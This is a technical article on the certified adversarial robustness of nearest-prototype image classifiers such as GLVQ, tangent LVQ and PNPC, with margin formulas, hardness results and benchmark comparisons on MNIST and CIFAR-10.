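The fraction is the distance from one prototype to the other via the input, divided by the direct distance between them. It is never less than 1, which proves the theorem a second time for this case. It equals 1 only if the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes, in which case the hypothesis margin is exact. In the running example the two distances are 5.47 and 5, so the hypothesis margin is close to exact.

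On real images, the hypothesis margin is usually much smaller than the exact radius. A new handwritten digit differs from every prototype in many details that have nothing to do with its class, which makes both distances large compared with the gap between the prototypes. If an input is 6 from the correct prototype and 7 from the incorrect one, and the two prototypes are 4 apart, the hypothesis margin is 0.5 but the exact radius is 1.625. On Voráček and Hein's MNIST model, the hypothesis margin averages 0.39 over the test set, about a fifth of the 1.86 average for the lower bound from the exact pairwise formula.

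(Their paper also gives a one-line example, with the input at 0, the correct prototype at 1 and the incorrect one at 2. The boundary is at 1.5. They print a hypothesis margin of 1, but the formula gives 0.5, so the gap is larger than they state.)

The loss is much smaller when the classifier's distance and the attack both use the ℓ∞ norm. For one such model on MNIST, the average hypothesis margin was 0.3545, and the best lower bound Voráček and Hein could compute was 0.3616.

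### Certifying a classifier with many prototypes

With several correct prototypes, an input pushed across one boundary may still be closest to another correct prototype. To change the label, the attacker has to move the input closer to some incorrect prototype $w_j$ than to every correct one, which gives one linear condition per correct prototype. The smallest perturbation that satisfies them all solves a quadratic program if its size is measured in ℓ2, or a linear program if it is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. Both are convex and can be solved in polynomial time. The exact radius is the size of the smallest such perturbation over all incorrect prototypes.

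Polynomial-time computation is a notable advantage over other classifiers. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard for ensembles of decision trees and for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. But a polynomial-time computation can still be slow. With the full MNIST training set as prototypes, each test image requires about 54,000 quadratic programs, one for each wrong-class example, and a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single program with 6,000 training examples.

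The cheap pairwise formula avoids most of this work. Write $\rho_{ij}$ for the distance from the input to the boundary between correct prototype $i$ and incorrect prototype $j$. An attacker heading for $j$ has to cross the boundary with every correct prototype, so the perturbation must be at least as large as the largest $\rho_{ij}$ for that $j$. The attacker chooses $j$, which gives the lower bound

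$$\text{exact radius} \;\ge\; \min_j \max_i \rho_{ij}.$$

Voráček and Hein proved that this bound is never worse than the hypothesis margin, and that this remains true even if one replaces the maximum by the single value for the closest correct prototype. The simplified bound takes about as many operations as the hypothesis margin itself, one pass over the prototypes. Their algorithm starts from it:

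1. Find the closest correct prototype and compute the distance to its boundary with each incorrect prototype. The smallest of these distances is a guaranteed radius.
2. Take the closest point on that boundary and check whether it is at least as close to the incorrect prototype as to *every* correct one. If it is, the attacker can get no further than this radius without reaching the decision boundary, so the radius is exact and the algorithm stops.
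3. If the check fails, solve the full program for that incorrect prototype. Its solution is a perturbation that really works, so its size is an upper bound on the exact radius.
4. Go through the other incorrect prototypes. Skip each one whose pairwise distance is already at least as large as the best upper bound, solve the program for the rest, and keep the smallest result.

Adding a second correct prototype at $(3, 0)$ to the running example shows why the check is necessary. The first step still gives 1.9, with the closest boundary point at $(2.14, 1.52)$, but the attack fails there because that point is 1.75 from the new correct prototype and 2.62 from the incorrect one. The quadratic program finds the point $(1.5, 2)$, which is exactly 2.5 from all three prototypes, and the exact radius is 2.06. Using both correct prototypes in the pairwise bound would give 2. The hypothesis margin is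 still 1.74 because the new prototype isn't the closest one.

Wang and colleagues' main speed-up comes from the dual of each quadratic program, a companion problem with one non-negative variable per correct prototype. Any allowed values of these variables give a valid lower bound on the perturbation, so a solver can stop as soon as the bound exceeds the size of the best attack already found. Allowing only one variable to be non-zero gives the pairwise formula. The full solution also has few non-zero variables, because a variable can be non-zero only if the best attack lies exactly on the corresponding boundary. In a sample of 100 MNIST programs, about 50 of 7,613 variables were non-zero on average. By updating one variable at a time and screening out wrong-class examples that could not give a better attack, Wang and colleagues reduced the number of programs per image from 54,000 to an average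 of 2.5.

Learned prototypes reduce the computation further. For the MNIST model with 400 prototypes per class, the check in the second step settled 32.6% of the correctly classified test images for ℓ2 attacks. The others needed an average of 1.8 quadratic programs each, out of a possible 3,600, and certification took about half a second per image. For a CIFAR-10 model with 128 prototypes per class, the check settled 73%.

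### Pixels can't leave the range from 0 to 1

The formulas so far allow the attacker to make a black pixel darker than black. Actual images have pixel values between 0 and 1, and excluding perturbations that leave this range can only increase the guaranteed radius.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the first white and the second black, so $x = (1, 0)$. If the correct prototype is $(0.5, 0.1)$ and the incorrect one is $(1, 0.6)$, the boundary consists of the points whose two values add up to 1.1. An unrestricted attacker can reach it by brightening each pixel by 0.05, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.071. But the first pixel is already as bright as possible, so the smallest allowed change is to brighten the second by 0.1, which raises the radius to 0.1.

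With this restriction, the distance to a pairwise boundary no longer has a one-line formula, but sorting the pixels by when they hit their limit still gives it quickly. Voráček and Hein compute the restricted distance only where the unrestricted one is small enough to matter. On their MNIST model, the restriction raises the average lower bound from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99. Using pairwise boundaries instead of the hypothesis margin made a much larger difference, raising the average from 0.39 to 1.86. Computing the restricted bounds for the full test set takes 33 seconds, about 150 times faster than the exact calculation.

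### Which combinations are computationally hard

All of this assumes ℓ2 distances to the prototypes, for which the squared terms cancel and the boundaries are flat. Other distances produce curved boundaries. Voráček and Hein analysed how hard it is to compute the exact radius for each combination of classifier distance and threat norm, with pixels limited to $[0, 1]$. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve many famously difficult problems, and no such algorithm is known.

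| Distance used to classify | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

For an ℓ1 classifier under ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, the problem is hard even with only two prototypes. Suppose both prototypes are brighter than the input at some pixel, the incorrect one slightly more so. Brightening this pixel brings the input closer to both prototypes equally until it passes the correct prototype's value. Only the short stretch from there to the incorrect prototype's value helps the attacker. Each pixel therefore requires a certain amount of change and yields a certain gain, and the attacker must choose which pixels to change within a limit on the total perturbation. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Against an ℓ∞ attacker the difficulty disappears,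 because the limit applies to each pixel separately and the attacker need not choose between them.

For classifiers that use the ℓ∞ distance, the exact margin is easy to compute with two prototypes but hard to compute when several prototypes have the correct label. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. To get far enough from a correct prototype, the attacker may need to set at least one of several pixels to an extreme value, but the value that works against one prototype may be the opposite of what works against another. Voráček and Hein showed that such either-or conditions can encode 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three terms each.

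These results concern the worst case and the exact radius. The hypothesis margin is still a valid lower bound that takes little computation whenever the classifier and the attacker use the same norm, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ∞ classifiers, pairwise bounds are also available for all three kinds of attack.

### Training for a large radius

If the guaranteed radius is cheap to compute, one can also train the prototypes to increase it. Voráček and Hein call the result a provably adversarially robust nearest prototype classifier (PNPC). Training chooses the prototypes to maximise

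$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \min\{\, r(x_k),\, R \,\}, \qquad r(x) = \min_j \max_i \rho_{ij}(x),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training inputs. For a misclassified input, $r$ is negative and measures how far the input is on the wrong side of the boundary, so such inputs also pull the prototypes in a useful direction.

The cap $R$ on each radius stops a few inputs from dominating the average. Without it, radii of 5 and 0.1 for two inputs would score better in training than radii of 1.5 for both, because their average is 2.55. With a cap of 1.5, that average falls to 0.8, so radii of 1.5 for both score better.

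The objective can also be understood through a curve that shows, for each $t$ from 0 to $R$, the share of inputs with a guaranteed radius above $t$. If all the inputs are correctly classified, the average capped radius is the area under this curve. For two inputs with radii 0.5 and 2 and a cap of $R = 1.5$, the curve is at 100% up to 0.5 and at 50% from there to 1.5, so the area is 1, which is also the average of the capped radii, 0.5 and 1.5.

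The GLVQ cost has no such interpretation. With two prototypes and ℓ2 distances, it has the same numerator as the exact radius, apart from the sign. But the GLVQ cost divides by the sum of the squared distances from the input to the two prototypes, while the radius divides by twice the distance between the prototypes. In the earlier example where moving both prototypes improved the GLVQ cost but shrank the hypothesis margin, the exact radius also fell, from 1.9 to 0.95. Under the PNPC objective with a cap of 2, this would be a loss of half the robustness.

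But the better-matched objective doesn't automatically win. Saralajew and colleagues had tried a loss based directly on the hypothesis margin,

$$\max\{0,\; D^+ - D^- + 2\varepsilon\},$$

which falls to zero once an input's hypothesis margin reaches the budget $\varepsilon$. On MNIST with ℓ∞ distances, ordinary GLVQ training often gave higher guaranteed robustness at almost every budget, even though its cost contains no budget at all. They mention that losses built on the plain difference of distances can make training unstable, which is why GLVQ divides by the sum. PNPC training has the advantage of a tighter bound. It raised certified accuracy on MNIST but made little consistent difference on CIFAR-10.

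Saralajew and colleagues also observed that the guarantee can keep improving after clean accuracy has stopped improving, so ending training at that point sacrifices robustness. Tracking the guarantee takes little computation, because the classifier has already computed the distances and the hypothesis margin needs only one more subtraction per image. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a network by classifying many noisy copies of each image, took 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, while GLVQ certified the whole test set of 10,000 in that time.

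### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee helps a defender only when the original input is correctly classified. For a misclassified input, the same proof shows that small perturbations can't change the wrong label. Certified robust accuracy counts only correctly classified inputs, so it can't exceed clean accuracy.

The correct label is unknown when a classifier is in use, so Saralajew and colleagues proposed computing the margin for the label the classifier has assigned. If this margin is larger than the budget, the input can't be a perturbed version of an image with a different predicted label. Rejecting every input with a smaller margin therefore catches every perturbation within the budget that changed the classifier's answer. It also rejects harmless inputs, about 20% of the MNIST test set at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An image that the classifier would have mislabelled without any attack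 can still pass.

The guarantee also holds only for the stated norm. For example, a certified ℓ2 radius of 2 doesn't cover the one-pixel shift of the striped image. Matrix LVQ has the same limit because its margins are measured in the learned distance $\lVert Q(x - w) \rVert$, where $Q$ is a learned matrix, rather than in pixel values. If $Q$ stretches one pixel's value tenfold, changing that pixel by 0.1 may be enough to cross a margin of 1 in the learned distance. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this is why matrix LVQ had looked fragile in ordinary robustness tests despite its large margins in the learned distance.

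The remedy is to divide the margin by the largest stretch. Khan and colleagues prove more generally that if a transformation has Lipschitz constant $L$ around an input, a radius of $\varepsilon$ after the transformation guarantees a radius of $\varepsilon / L$ before it. $L$ is easy to compute for a matrix, but usually not for a deep network in front of the prototypes.

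## Measured robustness of prototype classifiers on pixels

A guaranteed radius can be valid but too small to matter, so the radii of trained prototypes need to be measured on real images. In 2019, before exact radii were available for learned prototypes, Saralajew and colleagues attacked GLVQ and tangent LVQ on MNIST and compared them with an ordinary four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. The adversarially trained network was the most robust known model for MNIST at the time.

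They trained each LVQ method twice, once with a single prototype per class and once with enough prototypes to reach about a million parameters. That meant 128 points per class for GLVQ and ten 12-dimensional subspaces per class for tangent LVQ. (They also tested matrix LVQ, whose learned distance raises problems of its own.)

Five of their nine attacks use gradients. These are FGSM, its ℓ2 counterpart FGM, two methods that take many small steps (BIM and MIM), and DeepFool, which treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat and heads for the closest one. The other four need only the classifier's outputs:

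- Gaussian blur.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.
- The Pointwise attack, which starts from a distorted image that the classifier gets wrong and resets pixels to their original values for as long as the label stays wrong.
- The Boundary attack, which starts from a similar image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

Each of the 10,000 test images was scored by the size of the smallest perturbation that any attack had found in a given norm, or as zero if the classifier misclassified the unperturbed image. Robust accuracy is the share of images whose score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds were 1.5 in ℓ2, 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 12 pixels in ℓ0. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1.5 can turn two pixels from black to white, or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.05.

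| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CNN | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| Tangent LVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% |
| Tangent LVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the larger LVQ models did clearly better than both the ordinary CNN and the adversarially trained network, even though they had no adversarial training. Under ℓ∞ attacks, they did almost as badly as the ordinary CNN, while the adversarially trained network kept 93% accuracy.

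One reason for the reversal is that the adversarially trained network was trained against this same threat. Its robustness didn't carry over to the other norms, and the Pointwise attack reduced its accuracy to 1% by changing at most 12 pixels. The other reason is that the ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3 allows very large perturbations. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 threshold. The median successful ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.19 for GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class and 0.12 for the ordinary CNN. GLVQ was therefore somewhat more robust than the CNN in ℓ∞ too, but a threshold of 0.3 is too high to show the difference.

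The LVQ models' ℓ2 robustness comes with lower accuracy on unperturbed digits. GLVQ misclassifies 5% of them and tangent LVQ 3%, compared with 1% for the networks.

Adding prototypes improved both clean and robust accuracy. Some of the gain in robust accuracy follows from the gain in clean accuracy, because images that are misclassified without an attack count as failures. But GLVQ also became more robust on the images it classified correctly. With one prototype per class, 59% of those images withstood the ℓ2 attacks (49 out of 83), compared with 72% with 128 prototypes. Tangent LVQ with one subspace per class matched GLVQ with 128 prototypes, using about a tenth of the parameters. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the images of a digit lie close to a flat surface, which one subspace can describe but many points are needed to approximate.

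The successful perturbations were also easier to interpret. Many of the images that fooled GLVQ and tangent LVQ looked like blends of two digits. To make tangent LVQ misclassify a 4, for example, the Pointwise attack had to close the top into a ring, as in a 9. Such blends are expected for GLVQ, because the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that crosses a single boundary is a multiple of the difference between two prototypes. If the prototypes look like digits, that difference is one digit minus another.

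### Was it gradient masking?

All of these figures are upper bounds on robustness. On every GLVQ and tangent LVQ model, the single-step FGM attack found no successful perturbation of any size for more than half of the images. This looks suspicious because useless gradients could cause it.

The other attacks, though, suggest that GLVQ's gradients were not masked. Masking usually makes black-box attacks stronger than gradient-based ones, but BIM, which also relies on gradients, was the strongest ℓ2 attack on GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class. It reduced accuracy to 68%, while the black-box Boundary attack reduced it to 76%. The adversarially trained network showed the pattern expected from masking, with 94% accuracy under BIM and 52% under the Boundary attack. Saralajew and colleagues suspected that its gradients were masked. If so, a better attack might reduce its accuracy below 52% and widen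 GLVQ's lead.

Exact radii can settle the question, unlike these signs, because computing them doesn't depend on an attack succeeding. In 2022, Voráček and Hein computed them for a later GLVQ model with 256 prototypes per class and a clean accuracy of 95.8%. Its exact robust accuracy is 69.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, 67.1% at 1.58 and 53.5% at 2.

This doesn't prove that the 2019 model's true figure was 68%, because that was a different model. But it shows that GLVQ can really be this robust on MNIST, which leaves little for gradient masking to explain.

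The attacks came much closer to the exact robust accuracy than the original proof did. In 2020, Saralajew and colleagues used the hypothesis margin to certify the later model, but could prove a robust accuracy of only 34.4% at a perturbation size of 1.58, about half the exact figure.

Less is known about the robustness of tangent LVQ, because the exact method covers only point prototypes. For a later model with ten subspaces per class, the hypothesis margin gives a proven robust accuracy of 44.7% at a budget of 1.58. Saralajew and colleagues ran AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks of 2019, on a smaller model with two subspaces per class and measured 67.8% accuracy at the same budget. Tangent LVQ therefore kept much of its accuracy under a better attack, but nobody has proved that its robust accuracy is as high as 77%.

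Prototypes alone don't make a classifier robust. Robust soft LVQ, which wasn't designed to resist adversarial attacks despite its name, adds up weighted similarities to all the prototypes of a class. It trains them with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. In Saralajew and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments on MNIST, it had a clean accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for GLVQ. PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to zero, while GLVQ kept 83.6%. The two methods differ in both decision rule and loss, so the experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

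### PNPC against other certified classifiers

PNPC, the classifier that Voráček and Hein trained to have large guaranteed radii, did better than GLVQ. With 400 prototypes per class it reached 97.3% clean accuracy on MNIST and an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% at 1.58. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier and five networks designed for certification:

| Classifier | Proved at ℓ2 1.58 | Left by attacks at ℓ2 1.58 | Clean accuracy |
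| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNPC | 73.0% | 73.0% | 97.3% |
| GLVQ | 67.1% | 67.1% | 95.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 47.3% | 47.3% | 96.9% |
| GloRob | 62.8% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| OrthConv | 61.0% | 75.5% | 98.1% |
| LocLip | 55.8% | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| BCP | 47.9% | 64.7% | 92.4% |
| CAP | 44.5% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

PNPC has the highest proven accuracy, about six points above GLVQ and ten above GloRob, the best of the networks, but it may not be the most robust classifier in the table. The proven figures are exact for the prototype classifiers, whereas GloRob's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 62.8% and 81.9%, and the upper part of that range is well above PNPC. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such gaps arise in networks with a known Lipschitz constant. The certificate assumes that the winning class's lead shrinks as fast as the constant allows.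 Where the lead shrinks more slowly, the decision boundary is farther away than the certified distance.

The attack figures for most of the networks are probably too high as well, since they come from weaker attacks than AutoAttack. The exception is OrthConv, which Voráček and Hein trained themselves and attacked with AutoAttack. They reported its best certified result from 20 configurations. They had to pad the digits to fit an architecture designed for CIFAR-10, and they admit that this was probably not the best way to adapt it.

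More prototypes do not always make a classifier more robust. The nearest-neighbour classifier has 15 times as many reference points as PNPC and almost the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is 26 points lower. This is plausibly because its boundary has to pass between individual training images, including unusual ones that lie close to another class, whereas training can move PNPC's prototypes to positions that leave more room between classes.

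Randomized smoothing is harder to rank because its results depend on the amount of noise. With noise of σ = 0.5, a smoothed network had a clean accuracy of 98.7%. Its certified accuracy at a budget of 1.5 was 81.8%, compared with 75.5% for PNPC. At a budget of 2, its certified accuracy was zero, compared with 56.1% for PNPC.

The sudden drop comes from the vote among noisy copies of the image. The certified radius is σ times a number that grows with the winning class's share of that vote. Even a unanimous vote among finitely many copies isn't enough to prove a share of 100%, so the radius has a ceiling, which is about 1.9 with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 copies. Doubling σ to 1 raises the ceiling, but clean accuracy was then 93.7%, and certified accuracy was 62.7% at a radius of 1.5 and 44.9% at a radius of 2, all lower than PNPC's. Smoothing's guarantee is also only probabilistic, with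 a small chance of error for each image.

PNPC's certificates are much cheaper. Its fastest pairwise bounds prove 67% at 1.58 for the MNIST test set in under two seconds.

### Several norms at once, and prototypes for ℓ∞

Because the boundaries between ℓ2 prototypes are flat, one can compute exact radii for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on the same classifier. This allows a stricter test, in which the attacker may choose any of the three norms for each image. Voráček and Hein used budgets of 1 in ℓ1, 0.3 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞, and compared PNPC with MMR-Universal, a network that Croce and Hein had trained for this purpose.

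| Classifier | ℓ1, 1 | ℓ2, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNPC | 96.2% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| GLVQ | 94.2% | 93.2% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.0% | 93.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| MMR-Universal | 79.2% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 79.2% |

These are all proven accuracies. For the prototype classifiers, the last column matches the ℓ∞ column because the ℓ∞ budget is by far the most demanding. PNPC's ℓ2 radii are on average about twelve times its ℓ∞ radii, so an image that withstands a perturbation of 0.1 in ℓ∞ will typically withstand about 1.2 in ℓ2, four times what this test requires. PNPC's lead over MMR-Universal is again in proven accuracy. MMR-Universal kept 87.6% accuracy under attack in the combined test, so its true robust accuracy could be slightly higher than PNPC's.

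When the classifier measures its own distances in ℓ∞, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is 78.7% for PNPC and 80.8% for GLVQ. In 2019, GLVQ with a different distance had kept only 5% accuracy at that budget, so the distance used to classify matters far more here than the choice between these two training methods. At a budget of 0.4, PNPC is ahead, with 65.6% against 61.3% for GLVQ.

Even so, networks are well ahead in this norm. Two certified networks, CROWN-IBP and one made of "ℓ∞-neurons", have certified accuracies of about 93% at a perturbation size of 0.3 and clean accuracies above 98%. A tighter proof couldn't close the gap, because attacks had already reduced PNPC's accuracy to 78.9% and GLVQ's to 81.0%. The ℓ∞-neuron network is related to prototype classifiers, because each of its units computes the ℓ∞ distance from its input to a learned point. This distance has a Lipschitz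 constant of 1, and stacking the units in layers keeps the constant at 1, so the network gains the flexibility of several layers and can still be certified.

### Adding up evidence from shared components

One inefficiency of LVQ is that each prototype belongs to a single class, so two classes with a common feature can't share one. Saralajew and colleagues published a classifier in 2025 that removes this restriction. It has a set of reference images called components, and it measures the similarity of the input to each of them by

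$$s_k(x) = e^{-\lVert x - w_k \rVert / \sigma_k},$$

where the learned number $\sigma_k$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The score of class $c$ is

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k \big( a_{ck}\, s_k(x) + b_{ck}\, (1 - s_k(x)) \big),$$

where the weights $a_{ck}$ and $b_{ck}$ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each class. The first term counts the presence of a component as evidence for the class, and the second counts its absence. Without the absence terms, this is a constrained version of a radial basis function (RBF) network, an older kind of classifier that adds up similarities to learned centres.

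Saralajew and colleagues compared several versions on MNIST, each with only 20 components, against LVQ models with two prototypes per class. The versions shown here use squared distances. The certified figures for LVQ come from the hypothesis margin.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 1.0 | Certified, ℓ2 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Tangent LVQ | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |
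| Components | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Components, trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Components with tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

Sharing components made the classifier more accurate than GLVQ and harder to attack, but almost none of its robustness can be proven. In the last row, the most extreme case, accuracy under attack is 84.5% but no images are certified.

The bound is loose because it applies the triangle inequality to every component separately. This amounts to assuming that a single perturbation can move the input straight away from all the components that support the correct class and straight towards all those that support a rival, which is usually impossible. The bound also shrinks in proportion to the smallest $\sigma_k$, so one component with a very steep similarity curve weakens the guarantee for every image. Using one $\sigma$ for all components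 raised the basic version's certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5 from 32.3% to 49.4%. In the version trained for robustness, using plain distances instead of squared ones raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1.0 from 15.2% to 35.0%, slightly above GLVQ's, while clean accuracy fell to 83.7%.

It is unclear how much of the robustness measured with AutoAttack is real. For GLVQ, exact certification showed that the estimates from attacks were roughly right and the old bound was far too low. The same could be true here, but no exact certification method exists for these classifiers. Saralajew and colleagues write that they don't know why all their shallow models withstand attacks so well, including those not trained to do so.

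### Whether the 2022 result still leads

The component classifier is no threat to PNPC's record on MNIST. At a budget of 1.58, the best certified accuracy among its versions was 17.4%, compared with PNPC's 73.0%. (The comparison is lopsided, since PNPC has 200 times as many reference points and an exact certificate.)

Newer networks are more serious rivals to PNPC. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues still cited PNPC as the best deterministic method for certified ℓ2 robustness on MNIST, but they relied on the 2022 comparison and didn't test any newer certified networks. Brau and colleagues describe many ways to build networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including recent ones such as BRO and LipNeXt, but deliberately don't rank them.

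PNPC's lead on MNIST is well established against the networks of 2022, but progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that it may not survive a comparison with those of 2026. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the best deterministic network in Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 comparison had a certified accuracy of 60.7%. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%, a gain of 21 points. On MNIST, a gain of just over ten points would have been enough for the 2022 networks to overtake PNPC.

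### Photographs

On CIFAR-10, classifiers with pixel prototypes misclassify about half of the test images even without an attack. GLVQ with 128 prototypes per class has a clean accuracy of 48.6%, and PNPC with 800 per class has 49.2%.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Proved at ℓ2 36/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLVQ | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| PNPC | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| GloRob | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| LocLip | 77.4% | 60.7% |

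The prototypes are still fairly stable on the images they classify correctly. GLVQ keeps 85% of its correct answers at this budget, while GloRob provably keeps 76%. GLVQ's problem is its low accuracy on unperturbed images.

Tangent LVQ does better with just one prototype per class, a 100-dimensional subspace. In Saralajew and colleagues' experiments, its clean accuracy was 59.5% and its certified accuracy was 44.0% at 36/255, even though they used only the loose hypothesis margin. That is higher than the exact figure for PNPC but far below the networks.

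The results are worse at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A GLVQ model that measures distances in ℓ∞ had a clean accuracy of 40.7%. The hypothesis margin guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 20.4%, and PGD attacks reduce accuracy to 20.5%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. For comparison, always guessing the same class would score 10%, and the top network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

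Using more prototypes does little to raise clean accuracy. PNPC has more than six times as many as GLVQ, but its clean accuracy is less than one percentage point higher. Nearest-neighbour classification, which uses all 50,000 training images as prototypes, reaches only 35.7%.

Pixel distance reflects class less well in photographs than in MNIST. MNIST digits are centred, similar in size, and drawn in white on black, so two images that differ a lot in their pixels usually differ in the shape of the digit. In photographs, most of the distance comes from features that have little to do with the class, such as lighting, background and the position of the object. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 produces an image at an ℓ2 distance of 5.5 from the original. Replacing an object that covers 8 by 8 pixels with a different object, if this changes each value there by 0.3, produces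 a distance of only 4.2. A nearest-prototype classifier would treat the second image as more similar to the original, although it shows a different object.

Tangent LVQ can ignore some of this variation if its subspaces include directions such as overall brightness, which may be why it did better. But as the view of a dog changes from front to side, its image doesn't move along a flat surface in pixel space. For photographs, Voráček and Hein therefore replaced pixel distance with a distance between features computed by a neural network.

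## Learned and perceptual distances

Since pixel distance suits photographs badly, one option is to let training choose the distance along with the prototypes. Generalized matrix LVQ does this with a matrix Ω, which it applies to both the input and the prototype before comparing them:

$$d_\Omega(x, w) = \lVert \Omega x - \Omega w \rVert.$$

Everything else works as in GLVQ. Ω can give less weight to pixels that vary for reasons unrelated to the class and more weight to those that separate the classes. Its entries also show which measurements matter. Saralajew and colleagues mention that medical researchers have used this to find markers of malignant adrenal tumours.

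Matrix LVQ did very badly in the 2019 attacks on MNIST classifiers, in which GLVQ and tangent LVQ did well:

| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 1.5 | Median successful ℓ2 perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CNN | – | 99% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 1.5 |
| Matrix LVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Matrix LVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0.6 |

Attacks can only overestimate robustness, so the 3% can't be blamed on a weak attack.

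The two models with one prototype per class are both linear classifiers, so both draw flat boundaries between the ten digits. Learning Ω changed where training placed those boundaries, which raised clean accuracy by 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 46 points.

### A margin in stretched units

The margin theorem does apply to matrix LVQ, but only in learned distances: a correct label is safe from a perturbation δ as long as $\lVert \Omega\delta \rVert$ stays below the hypothesis margin $m_\Omega$. A guarantee in pixels requires dividing this margin by the largest factor by which Ω can lengthen a vector, which is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$:

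$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{m_\Omega}{\sigma_{\max}}.$$

Suppose images have two pixels. The first is always 0.4 in class A and 0.5 in class B, while the second takes any value from 0 to 1 in both classes. The prototypes are at (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and Ω multiplies the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0. For a class A input at (0.4, 1), the correct prototype is at a learned distance of 0 and the incorrect one at 10 × 0.1 = 1. The projected margin is 0.5, but the pixel margin is only 0.5/10 = 0.05, and brightening the first pixel by that amount reaches the boundary.

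With the ordinary distance, the boundary between these prototypes would be in the same place, but the GLVQ cost for this input would be about −0.02 instead of −1, which is the lowest possible value. Training can therefore bring the cost close to that minimum by changing Ω, without moving the boundary farther from the data.

This also encourages the classifier to rely on faint differences. A third pixel might be about 0.2 in class A and 0.8 in class B, with occasional exceptions. The ordinary distance gives this pixel most of the influence because the difference is large, so an attacker starting from a typical image must make a change of about 0.3. Matrix LVQ can ignore the third pixel and use only the first, which always separates the classes. Its clean accuracy is then perfect, but a change of 0.05 is enough to cause a misclassification.

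Saralajew and colleagues rescaled Ω after every training step so that its squared entries added up to 1. This doesn't help, because rescaling changes the margin and the largest singular value by the same factor. Their Ω started with 784 equal singular values of 1/28, but training could still collapse all but one of them to zero, leaving a single direction with a singular value of 1. They suggest this collapse as a possible reason for the fragility. A known penalty pushes the singular values towards equality, but it was too numerically unstable for them to train a usable MNIST model.

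Dividing by $\sigma_{\max}$ can be too pessimistic, since the most stretched direction may have little to do with the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, derived the exact ℓ2 distance in pixels to the boundary between two reference points:

$$\rho = \frac{d_\Omega(x, w^-)^2 - d_\Omega(x, w^+)^2}{2\,\lVert \Omega^{\mathsf T}\Omega\,(w^+ - w^-) \rVert}.$$

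In the two-pixel example this is 1/20, again 0.05. They used the formula, together with quadratic programs for many reference points, to compute exact robust accuracies for nearest-neighbour classifiers with different distances. On MNIST the results were as follows:

| Distance | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | 96.7% | 88.8% | 47.9% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 86.0% | 16.1% |
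| LMNN | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 91.1% | 54.5% |

NCA and LMNN are older methods that learn a matrix to improve accuracy. LMNN does this by enlarging a margin, but like matrix LVQ, it measures that margin in the learned distance. Both methods were less robust than the ordinary distance on five of the six datasets. The exception was a dataset where the ordinary distance misclassified 32% of the unperturbed inputs.

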